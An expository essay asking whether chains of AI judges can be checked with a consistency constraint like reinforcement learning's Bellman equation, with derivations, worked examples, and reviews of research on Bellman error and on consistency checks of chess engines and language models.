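# Whether chains of learned AI evaluators admit consistency constraints like the Bellman equation

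## Learned evaluators, chains of them, and the Bellman equation

A learned evaluator, or judge, is a trained model that gives a score, probability or verdict on something, such as a game position, an answer to a question or a piece of writing. AI developers use evaluators to measure their models' outputs and to provide the signal that trains the next version. Evaluators make mistakes, so developers have begun to use a second evaluator to judge the first, and sometimes they train the first on the second one's scores. A chain of evaluators is a sequence in which each evaluator learns from the next or is judged by it.

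Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, has long had a way to check one evaluation against another. Its evaluators estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation, and the Bellman equation specifies how the estimate for one situation must relate to the estimate for the next. This is a consistency constraint, a relation that the true answers to several questions must satisfy, so a set of estimates that breaks it includes at least one error. It is much less clear whether chains of AI judges admit a comparable constraint. The Bellman equation relies on reward and (usually) discounting, and a chain of judges may have neither.

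### Why judges get judges

People usually use language models as judges to save money. Human evaluators are few and expensive, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), and older automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts overlapping words, track human opinion poorly on complex or creative work. Language-model judges scale better, but they tend to favour long answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and the output of models like themselves, and they occasionally invent their own criteria.

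A checker, which Silva and colleagues call a meta-judge, evaluates another evaluator's judgment. It receives the prompt and answer that the judge received, along with the judge's evaluation, and has to confirm, correct or criticise that evaluation.

*RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge this way. The judge sees a task, a response and a list of criteria, writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no on each criterion. A copy of the same model, updated during training, then grades that reasoning against a second rubric on how to evaluate well. That grade is the judge's reward. The design sensibly aims to penalize a judge that reaches the right verdict by bad reasoning. But the reward includes no verified labels for the individual steps and no input from a stronger model.

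Suppose a judge gives an essay seven out of ten, and the only reason to trust that score is that a checker approved it. We then need a reason to trust the checker, and adding a third evaluator raises the same problem again. In *RecurSE*, this regress becomes a loop because the judge and checker are the same model, so a flaw that the model cannot recognise in its own reasoning would go unpenalised. Silva and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about stacking evaluators in general. They argue that extra layers have limited value because language models share biases, and that meta-judging "mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth".

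In practice, people stop the regress by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample. This works when the labels are good and the sample resembles the cases that matter. It helps less with work that humans cannot grade well or cannot afford to grade, which is the work for which extra judges looked attractive.

Value estimates in reinforcement learning have the same kind of regress. Each situation's estimate depends on the estimate for the next, possibly without end. The arrangement still works in reinforcement learning, and there is a short proof that it does.

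### Deriving the equation

A state describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing what came earlier would not help predict what happens next. A policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The discount, γ, is a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

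The total discounted reward from time t onward, called the return, is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The value of a state s, V(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following the given policy. A value function assigns this value to every state. It is an evaluator in the sense above, with an unusually exact definition of what it evaluates.

Every term of the sum after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out leaves

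G(t) = r(t) + γ [ r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + … ] = r(t) + γ G(t+1)

which is the recursive form that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) builds its derivation on: today's return is today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's return. Now take the expected value of both sides, starting from s. The expected return from the next state s′ is by definition V(s′), provided that the state really does hold everything relevant to the future. So

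V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where E averages over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. This is the Bellman equation. There is one such equation for each state, and someone who knows the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states can solve the whole system as ordinary linear algebra.

The derivation assumes only that return is a sum, that the sum has the same form at every step, and that the state contains all the information relevant to future rewards. True values obey the equation because of these assumptions, so no one had to discover this by experiment. This distinguishes the equation from a rule of thumb such as "good judges should agree".

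### A worked example, and why errors shrink

In a process with three states, A leads to B, B leads to C, and leaving C gives a reward of 10 and ends the process. No other step gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of C is 10, the value of B is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of A is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Suppose an evaluator starts with every estimate 1 too high. An update simultaneously replaces each estimate with the reward on leaving that state plus 0.9 times the old estimate for the next state. The end of the process has value zero because nothing follows it.

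| | A | B | C | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | |
| Starting estimate | 9.1 | 10 | 11 | 1, 1, 1 |
| After one update | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| After two updates | 8.91 | 9 | 10 | 0.81, 0, 0 |
| After three updates | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the table, the estimate for C becomes exact immediately because its update uses only an actual reward and a known zero. Each later round makes the estimate for the state one step further back exact. The estimates that still depend on wrong ones also improve, because the discount reduces the error they inherit by a tenth.

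That second effect does not depend on the process ever ending. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. If we update any two sets of estimates, the rewards are the same in both updates, so they cancel when we subtract one result from the other. The new differences are then γ times averages of the old ones. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the largest distance between the two sets shrinks to at most γ times what it was. An update that shrinks this distance by at least some constant factor below one is called a contraction.

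A fixed point is a set of estimates that an update rule leaves unchanged. The true values are a fixed point because they satisfy the Bellman equation, and they are the only one. If there were two, an update would leave the distance between them unchanged, but it would also have to shrink that distance to at most 0.9 of its size. Both can be true only if the distance is zero, so the two fixed points must be the same. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) gives a proof along these lines for a finite number of states, adapted mainly from work by Blackwell in 1965.

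The same reasoning bounds how fast the error shrinks. After k updates, the largest error is at most γ^k times the original. Reducing an error of 1 to 0.01 takes at most about 46 updates with a discount of 0.9, and about 460 with a discount of 0.99. The bound that Chen and colleagues derive does not grow with the number of states, even though a system might have billions of them, but each update has to visit every state.

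The Bellman error of an estimated value function is the difference between the two sides of the equation, and its value error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. Anyone with the estimates and a model of the environment can compute the Bellman error, but computing the value error requires the true values. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates the uniqueness result in these terms: the Bellman error is zero at every state and action if and only if the value error is. The paper also shows that this result depends on the error being exactly zero everywhere, since estimates that nearly satisfy the equation can be badly wrong.

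### Learning from a later estimate

The updates in the table require someone to know where each state leads and what it pays. Usually nobody does. The obvious substitute is to let the process run to its end, see what total reward followed each state, and move each estimate towards that total. This goes by the name of Monte Carlo learning. Temporal-difference learning does something less patient. It moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached:

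V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, a one-sample version of the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation (with the opposite sign from the usual Bellman error). The learner uses this error to correct an earlier estimate with a later one.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey, then revises the predicted total to 40 minutes on finding rain at the car park, 35 after a clear highway, 40 behind a slow truck on the next road, and 43 on reaching the home street. The journey takes 43 minutes. When the driver left the highway, 20 minutes in, the estimate was 15 more minutes, but the rest of the drive took 23. A Monte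 Carlo learner uses this error of 8 minutes on arrival and, with a step size of one half, revises the estimate to 19. A temporal-difference learner can revise it before the drive ends. Ten minutes after leaving the highway, the driver is behind the truck and expects 10 more minutes, so the earlier estimate should have been about 20, and the same step size revises it to 17.5.

The temporal-difference correction is smaller here and rests on a guess, but successive corrections add up to the full error. The predictions after the highway exit changed by 5 minutes, then 3, then 0, which sum to the 8 minutes by which the estimate at the exit was wrong. In general, the differences between neighbouring estimates sum to the difference between the first estimate and the outcome, as long as the estimate for each point on the route stays fixed during the trip and later errors are suitably discounted.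 The sum equals the full error only because the last comparison is with arrival, where the clock reads 43 and the time to go is zero by definition. If the driver had never reached home, the changes would have added up only to the gap between the first estimate and the latest one.

Temporal-difference methods learn from later estimates, whereas conventional methods learn from the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used such a method before these methods were well understood. He proved that they converge in special cases and reported that, on most real-world prediction problems, they need less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and predict more accurately. A chain of evaluators is therefore not suspect merely because some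 of its estimates are learned from others.

### What an anchor is for

If two states, X and Y, lead only to each other, with zero reward at each step and no discount (γ = 1), the Bellman equations are V(X) = V(Y) and V(Y) = V(X). The true value of both states is zero because every reward is zero, but the equations also hold if both values are 5, or any other constant.

Learning does not help. If X starts at 3 and Y at 7, the full update keeps swapping them forever. Temporal-difference learning with a step size of one half moves X to 5, then Y to 6, then X to 5.5, and both settle at about 5.67. The estimates then pass every check against each other, but 5.67 is arbitrary, because it depends on their starting values and which was updated first.

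One exit is enough to fix this. Suppose Y leads back to X half the time and otherwise ends the process with a payment of 10, still with no discount. Then V(X) = V(Y), as before, but V(Y) = 5 + ½ V(X), so both values must be 10. The largest error halves every two rounds of updating. X never receives a payment directly, but it gets its value from Y, whose value depends partly on an actual payment.

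An anchor is a fact from outside the evaluators that constrains their estimates, such as a reward, a game result, a resolved forecast or a verified label. The closed pair also shows how anchors differ from the discount. With γ = 0.9 and no exit, V(X) = 0.9 V(Y) = 0.81 V(X), so both values must be zero. The discount alone ensures that there is only one solution, whatever the rewards are, and the rewards determine the values in that solution.

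If a developer rewards a learner with an AI judge's scores instead of game results, the Bellman equation still has exactly one solution and updates still contract towards it. But the values converge to an accurate forecast of the judge's scores, including its mistakes. The mathematics is the same whether a reward is based on fact or opinion, so someone has to check where the reward came from.

### Along time and up a chain

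Estimates can stand in line in two quite different directions, and loose talk of evaluators "bootstrapping" from each other tends to merge them.

One direction runs along time, from an unfinished piece of work to its end. A program halfway through a proof has some chance of finishing it, and ten lines later it may have a different chance. An equation can relate estimates of these two chances because both concern the same outcome, which is whether the work is a proof when it eventually stops. Value functions and the driver example both belong to this direction.

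The other direction is up the chain, from a judge to a checker that evaluates the judge. Each evaluator rates something different, since the judge rates an essay and the checker rates that rating. If the judge gives the essay seven out of ten and the checker finds the evaluation sound on four criteria out of five, no arithmetic turns the second score into a correction of the first. A developer can impose a relation, for instance by training the judge to predict the checker's verdict, but this ties the judge's output to that verdict by construction and leaves open whether the output is accurate about the essay.

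The Bellman equation relies on features of sequential tasks that have no obvious counterparts in a chain of evaluators. No reward arrives between a judge and its checker unless somebody arranges it. A task ends on its own, while a chain of judges ends wherever people stop adding them. There is a reason to discount future reward, but it is hard to think of one for counting the checker's error at nine tenths of the judge's. Total reward can also be split into steps because it is a sum, and the quality of an essay may not be a sum.

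Vertical chains may still have a useful constraint, but each part of the analogy with value functions needs its own justification. Four questions largely determine which parts hold.

1. **What relation links the estimates, and does it provably hold of the truth?** The Bellman equation follows from the definition of value. Agreement between two judges does not follow from the definition of a good essay, and two judges with the same weakness for long answers will agree on the wrong one.

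2. **What outside fact enters, and where?** In the three-state example a single payment at C settled the value of A, two steps away, because every step between them was exact. A human label attached to the topmost judge reaches the bottom of the chain only through all the judges in between.

3. **Do the relation and the fact together leave only one solution?** A fact can be real and still leave part of the system loose. Put the closed pair X and Y beside the row from A to C, with no discount, and the payment at C fixes three values and leaves the other two as free as before.

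4. **Does an update shrink error or amplify it?** Small differences in the factor decide the matter over a long chain. If each link passes on 0.9 of the error it receives, an error of 1 falls to about 0.35 after ten links. If each passes on 1.1, it grows to about 2.6.

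## A value function that nearly satisfies the equation and is still wrong

The uniqueness proof covers estimates that satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at every state. Trained evaluators almost never do, and a chain of judges would also satisfy any constraint only approximately. Fujimoto and colleagues asked whether a small inconsistency, measured as a low Bellman error, indicates an accurate estimate, measured as a low value error. They studied this for policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of one fixed policy from recorded steps. Their value functions score an action taken in a state, but the same argument applies to scoring states alone and is easier to follow that way.

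### How a shared bias cancels

Write the estimate at a state s as V(s) + Δ(s), the true value plus the value error. The true values satisfy the equation, so they drop out of the Bellman error ε(s) and leave

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ E[Δ(s′)]

The Bellman error is therefore the value error at s minus the discounted value error expected at the next state. If both estimates are too high by similar amounts, most of the error cancels. The table gives some cases for a process that never ends, with a discount of 0.99.

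| Estimate | Average size of value error | Average size of Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 too high everywhere | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 too high or 1 too low, at random | 1 | 1 |
| 50 too high everywhere | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 too high everywhere | 100 | 1 |

In the random case, neighbouring errors have the same sign half the time, giving a Bellman error of 0.01, and opposite signs the other half, giving 1.99. A developer who picked the lower Bellman error would prefer the estimate that is 50 too high to the one that is off by 1 in a random direction. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such reversals exist for every process and every discount strictly between 0 and 1, and that the gaps can be arbitrarily large. The most damaging errors are those that neighbouring estimates share, and a bias common to a whole chain of judges raises the same worry.

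The bias appears in full only at the last step of an episode, because no later estimate follows it. An estimate that is 100 too high has a Bellman error of 100 there, but over an episode of 1,000 steps this raises the average Bellman error only from 1 to about 1.1.

Applying the identity repeatedly, at s, then at the next state and so on, gives the value error in terms of Bellman errors:

Δ(s) = E[ ε(s) + γ ε(s′) + γ² ε(s″) + … ]

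The value error is a discounted sum of Bellman errors, just as a return is a discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99 the weights add up to 100, so a Bellman error of 1 with the same sign at every step gives a value error of 100. Bellman errors that alternate in sign mostly cancel. The usual summaries, the mean absolute and the mean squared Bellman error, discard the signs. Without the signs, we can only bound the value error. If the largest Bellman error is C in absolute value, the largest absolute value error is between C/(1+γ) and C/(1−γ).

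For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, that range is about 0.5 to 100. The same limits hold for average errors weighted by how often the policy visits each state in the long run. Neither limit can be tightened in general, because an error of 100 in every state reaches the upper one, and errors of about +0.5 and −0.5 in two states that lead only to each other reach the lower one.

The formula also shows that the uniqueness result needs only the states the policy can reach from s. If the Bellman error is zero at all of them, the estimate at s is exactly right, whatever the estimates are elsewhere. If the error never exceeds 0.001 at any reachable state, no value there is off by more than 0.1. But confirming this requires checking every reachable state, and recorded data rarely include them all.

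### A missing successor state

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states. The first, s₀, leads to s₁, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The data contain only the step from s₀ to s₁, so a developer can check only one equation, V(s₀) = γ V(s₁), which has two unknowns. For any number C, setting V(s₀) = C and V(s₁) = C/γ makes the Bellman error zero, although the value error at s₀ is C. If instead V(s₀) = 0 and V(s₁) = −C/γ, the Bellman error at s₀ is C even though the estimate there is correct.

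Discounting forced the closed pair X and Y to zero, but it does not help here because the equation for s₁ is missing. A single reachable successor outside the data allows infinitely many wrong solutions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a fuller example. An operator keeps or replaces an engine at low or high mileage, so there are four combinations of state and action, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy under evaluation replaces the engine at high mileage, but the data omit that combination. The survey sets the missing estimate 10 too high and solves the equations for the other three. The Bellman error on those three is then zero up to rounding, but their estimates, which should be between 4.1 and 5.3, are between 7.4 and 9 too high. For example, keeping a high-mileage engine leads directly to the missing combination, so its estimate is too high by 0.9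 × 10 = 9.

### Three training methods on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training value functions on five standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They used on-policy data, one million steps taken by the policy being evaluated. Both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so a single recorded step was enough to compute a Bellman error exactly. The researchers measured true values by resetting the simulator to a given state and action and running the policy for 1,000 steps.

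They compared three methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the equation to minimise the squared difference between them. Fitted Q-evaluation, like temporal-difference learning, corrects only the current estimate. It takes the next estimate from a slowly updated copy of the network, so its target stays fixed during an update. Monte Carlo regression fits the estimates to observed returns.

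Residual minimisation generally had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo, but residual minimisation typically had the highest value error. On Humanoid, a task with a simulated human body, its mean squared Bellman error was 1.1, compared with 46 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 6% of the average true value, compared with 2% for fitted Q-evaluation. Both value errors are fairly small, so with this much on-policy data the problem is mainly how to choose between value functions.

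A smaller experiment isolated the effect of shared bias. The researchers trained each method on a single 1,000-step run that contained every relevant transition, so missing data could not explain the result. The table gives the average Bellman error, then the average value error.

| Task | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
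| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |

The ranking by Bellman error is exactly the reverse of the ranking by value error on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the two rankings agree on Ant. The ratio of value error to Bellman error reached 77 on Hopper, near the theoretical limit of 100.

The results are much worse off-policy, where the data came from a noisier version of the policy being evaluated. At noise level 0.3, for instance, the robot took a completely random action 30% of the time and a perturbed version of the intended action otherwise. The Humanoid results below list the mean squared Bellman error first, then the value error as a fraction of the average true value.

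| Noise level | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11, 0.06 | 45.58, 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53, 0.69 | 137.83, 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16, 0.70 | 633.68, 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.63 | 483.69, 0.10 |

From the first row to the last, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell by a factor of about 16 while its value error grew tenfold. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 off-policy datasets, though often by a smaller margin than on Humanoid. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of fitted Q-evaluation, because it diverged in several runs on two HalfCheetah datasets and the researchers excluded those runs. The exclusion does not affect the finding that residual minimisation had low Bellman errors but large value errors.

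Residual minimisation probably does worse because, as in the two-state example, it can lower its loss by moving the next estimate to match the current one, whether or not either is right. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps its target fixed during an update, so it has to move the current estimate. Its largest error on the recorded states shrinks whenever the discounted errors of its targets are smaller than that error. Whether they are smaller depends on how well the network generalises to successor states it has not been trained on. Fitted Q-evaluation is a better way to train, but its loss tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did.

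Bellman error was informative in one setting. For value functions trained by residual minimisation and tested on on-policy data, its correlation with value error was between 0.74 and 0.99. For those trained by fitted Q-evaluation, the range was 0.11 to 0.81. When the test data had a noise level of 0.1, all five correlations for residual minimisation turned negative. So a developer can reasonably use Bellman error to compare versions of one evaluator trained by residual minimisation, on states that the policy visits, but it is a poor way to compare evaluators trained by different methods.

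### Tests that recover some of the lost information

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* repeated the comparison on a model of economic growth, using 2,000 recorded steps that covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible combinations of state and action. Residual minimisation reached a Bellman error about 1,500 times lower than fitted Q-evaluation, but its average value error was 7.38, against 7.31 for fitted Q-evaluation, a difference well within the variation between runs. This supports the main finding, that a low Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values, but not the finding that fitted Q-evaluation is more accurate. The survey's test was harder and somewhat different, because it measured value error over all 4,795 combinations and trained both methods towards the value of the best next action instead of the value of a fixed policy's next action.

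Random transitions add a difficulty that the MuJoCo tasks avoided. Each recorded step has only one successor, so the squared temporal-difference error equals, on average, the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target (the reward plus the discounted next estimate). That variance differs between candidate value functions, so a wrong candidate can have a lower error than the true one if its estimates vary little from one successor to another. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) fits a separate regression for each candidate to estimate the right-hand side of the equation. This removes the variance, but the result is still a Bellman error, in which shared biases cancel. If the recorded features omit part of the state, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the Bellman error. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) cites a proof by Sutton and Barto that two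 environments can produce identical observations and still have different Bellman errors.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) offers a more promising approach. It multiplies one candidate's Bellman error by the difference between that candidate and another, then averages the products. If the other candidate is correct, the difference is the first one's value error, so the score is the average of Δ(s) × ε(s). The estimate that is 100 too high everywhere then scores 100 × 1 = 100, and the one that is off by a random 1 scores 1, although their Bellman errors were the same size. Because the score does not square the temporal-difference error, random transitions make it noisier but do not bias it.

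Nobody knows in advance which candidate is closest to the truth, so the method compares each candidate with all the others and selects the one whose worst score is lowest. A penalty limits the damage from comparisons with bad candidates. The accuracy guarantee requires the average product to be at least some fixed fraction of the average squared value error. This always holds, with a fraction of 1 − γ, when the data come from the policy's own long-run behaviour, but it can fail off-policy. Reweighting the data to match the policy's own visits removes this condition, but it requires estimating the weights and cannot make up for states missing from the data.

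On the main set of Hopper tests, selecting by squared temporal-difference error gave an average error of 6.75 in the estimated value of the policy, compared with 1.78 for the new method. On a broader benchmark, the corresponding errors were 73% and 60% of the range between the best and worst policies. This improvement is modest, an older tournament method did slightly better, and an error of 60% is still very large.

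van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker test that is easier to carry out. It groups states by their predicted value and checks whether the prediction matches the average reward plus discounted next estimate within each group. They describe passing it as "not a guarantee of value accuracy", and a small example shows why. Suppose half of all states pay 0 forever, the other half pay 1 forever, and the discount is 0.9, so the true values are 0 and 10. An evaluator that predicts 5 for every state passes, because the average reward of 0.5 plus 0.9 × 5 is 5, but every prediction is wrong by 5.

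Their bound on value error is the sum of two terms, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by a factor for how well the data cover the relevant states. The first term measures how badly the predictions fail this grouped test, and a developer can estimate it from recorded steps. The second is the error that would remain after the best possible rescaling of the predictions, which depends on the unknown true values. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 5.

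## A chess engine whose evaluations are checked against each other

Researchers could measure true values on the simulated robots, but they can't do so for a chess position from the middle of a game. Its true value is the result under best play by both sides, which nobody can compute. A grandmaster couldn't settle it either, because the best engines play far better than any human. Matches measure an engine's overall strength but don't show which of its evaluations were wrong.

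Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look instead for contradictions among an evaluator's answers. They use rules of the form "if the inputs satisfy a relation P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q." A human can verify P, even though nobody knows the true answers. If an evaluator's answers break Q, at least one is wrong. We can't tell which from the rule alone, but we can sometimes calculate a minimum size for the mistake. If two positions must have the same value and an engine rates them 0.6 and 0.1, at least one of those evaluations is off by 0.25 or more. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is hard to establish.

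### Two checks along the game and two across the board

Fluri and colleagues mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Its neural network evaluates positions, and a search through possible continuations refines the result. The evaluation is the expected outcome for the player to move, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. A difference of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of winning probability if the chance of a draw stays the same.

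Two of the four checks follow the game forward by one move. In the forced-move check, the player has only one legal move, so playing it cannot change who is winning. In the recommended-move check, the player makes the move that Leela rates best. The other two checks compare different versions of a single position. Board transformations rotate or reflect the position. They apply only to positions without pawns or castling rights, because pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. Position mirroring, which works on any position, swaps White's and Black's set-ups and passes the turn to the other colour.

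Under best play, true values satisfy

V(s) = max [ −V(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the positions s′ that a legal move can reach. This is the Bellman equation for best play. It takes the best action where the earlier version averaged over a policy's actions. Chess pays nothing until the game ends, so there is no intermediate reward, and there is no discount (γ = 1). The minus sign appears because the opponent is the player to move in s′.

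With one legal move, the maximum has a single term and V(s) = −V(s′), so the forced-move check is a one-step Bellman test and the difference it measures is a Bellman error. The recommended-move check is the same test with Leela's recommended move in place of the maximum. For true values, this version holds only if that move is a best move, since a worse one would lower the player's prospects. But Leela's evaluation of a position comes from its estimate for the move it recommends. Both numbers therefore estimate how the game will end after that move, and a large gap between them is a mistake whether or not the move is best.

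The two symmetries have no counterpart in the Bellman equation. They come from the rules of chess and relate positions that don't have to follow each other in play. A symmetry requires no sequence of steps and no reward, so it could also constrain an evaluator that judges things that don't unfold over time.

An evaluation can legitimately change a little after a recommended move. Suppose that Leela rates a position at 0.4 for White, both sides follow its recommendations, and White wins 60 half-moves later (a half-move is one player's turn). The result is 1, so White's evaluation has to rise by 0.6 along the way, an average of 0.01 per half-move. These changes add up to the error in the first evaluation, just as the driver's revisions added up to the error in the first prediction. Fluri and colleagues put the unavoidable drift at around 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and do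 not count it as a failure. An engine with perfect knowledge would rate every position −1, 0 or 1 and show no drift. The drift comes from using intermediate numbers to express uncertainty, as is also done with probabilities, to which Fluri and colleagues applied their framework too.

### How often Leela failed

For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Board transformations required pawnless positions, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 artificial ones, with the same four pieces for each side. They applied seven symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. Leela searched 400 nodes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of positions where the difference exceeded each threshold.

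| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large differences are rare, but in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%), playing Leela's chosen move changed its evaluation by more than half a point. The rows are hard to compare with each other because the first counts the worst of several comparisons on artificial positions, which makes failures more likely. Leela probably does well on mirroring because it always scores a position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so exchanging the colours changes little.

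One failure came from a master-level game. Leela, playing Black, recommended moving a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to force checkmate. The consistency check shows only that the two estimates for the rook move cannot both be right. The forced checkmate shows that the 68% estimate was wrong. Black may still have had good chances before the move, if a better one was available. In that case, Leela's mistake was overrating the rook move, and an engine that plays its highest-rated move can lose a game through such a mistake.

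### More search, and a search for failures

Search partly enforces the Bellman equation, because it bases a position's evaluation on the evaluations of later positions. The recommended-move check failed at the 0.05 threshold on 53.9% of positions with a single node (almost no search), 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut failures by a factor of three at this threshold and by a factor of up to 6.6 at higher ones. Fluri and colleagues found a nearly straight line when they plotted failures against the amount of search on logarithmic scales. On that trend, halving the failures takes about two to four times as much search, depending on the threshold.

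These rates describe positions that were not selected for difficulty. To find larger inconsistencies, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined pawnless positions and kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees. Leela used 1,600 nodes per position, and the random and genetic searches each covered 50,000 positions. Differences above 0.75 made up 0.01% of positions in the random search and 0.09% in the first genetic run. This ninefold ratio is imprecise because it compares roughly 5 positions with 45, but a second genetic run reached 0.2%. Differences above 0.05 were less common in the genetic search (about 9%, compared with 15%). A low average failure rate is therefore weak reassurance if something might steer the evaluator towards its worst inputs, as training a model against its scores could do.

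### Stockfish and a dispute over what failures mean

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, which uses a different search method, after adjusting its search until it matched Leela's strength over at least 1,000 games. At the 0.05 threshold, Stockfish failed the mirroring check on 25% of positions, compared with Leela's 0.4%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since Stockfish treats a position as certainly won or lost sooner than Leela does. Two versions of Stockfish with the same amount of search, one with a neural evaluation and the other with an older handwritten one, allow a cleaner comparison. The handwritten version is much weaker, yet it failed about as often (25.8%). So this failure rate, like the Bellman error of differently trained value functions, was a poor guide to which evaluator was better.

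Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) doubt that such failures matter. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, they repeated an earlier, separate set of Stockfish tests, including symmetry checks and a check on recommended moves. The original failures reappeared when Stockfish looked 10 half-moves ahead, which is shallow by current standards. Searching 20 half-moves ahead did not reduce failures overall on the original mix of positions, many of them random or artificial. But on 21,000 positions from online games, failures of one symmetry check at that depth almost disappeared once the researchers ignored differences below about a third of a pawn. They also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every position the failures stopped beyond some depth.

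Martin and colleagues traced most of the shallow failures to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Rotating the board changes that order, which changes the lines the search skips. When they forced the order to match, the difference disappeared in 95% of the random positions that had shown one at depth 10, and in about two-thirds of the real ones. They call the asymmetry a feature, because enforcing symmetry would slow Stockfish down without making it play better.

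That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it doesn't make two different evaluations of equivalent positions both correct. Martin and colleagues also found plain errors in which Stockfish, at depth 20, found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the equivalent board. This happened in more than 3% of random positions and 0.4% of real ones. Their results show that the failure rate depends heavily on which positions are tested and how much the engine searches, so a single figure for an engine means little. They did not test Leela.

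Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, extended the symmetry checks to six language models, five of which answered without step-by-step reasoning. Each check used 500 pairs of positions, and a pair counted as consistent if its two evaluations were within three pawns of each other. On pawnless boards rotated by 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and in 818 answers they reported that one side had more than one king, although no position did. They were apparently misreading the text that encodes the board, a more basic fault than misjudging the position. On the other checks, the more consistent models were generally also more accurate, measured against Stockfish, and the two rankings differed only in the top two places. Consistency and accuracy can therefore go together across evaluators of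 very unequal quality, even though they did not across the versions of Stockfish.

### What ties the values down, and what the checks miss

Chess has no discount, so the contraction argument does not apply. The equations still have only one solution, provided that the state includes the move counts and repetitions on which the drawing rules depend. The rules give every finished game a result and prevent endless play by declaring draws, so the values can be worked out step by step backward from the end, as in the three-state example.

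Leela's networks learn from the results of finished games that Leela plays against itself (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022, *On the Road to Perfection?*), and no human opinion enters the score. Because both players are imperfect, these results are only an approximate guide to best play. The four checks don't use these results, so an evaluator that rated every position 0 would pass them all.

As with value functions, an error that both positions share can cancel, but the minus sign changes which errors cancel. The table shows the difference each check would find if the evaluations were exactly right except for a bias of 0.2, assuming the move played is a best move and captures no knight.

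| Bias of 0.2 in favour of | Forced or recommended move | Board transformation | Position mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The player to move | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The side with more knights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

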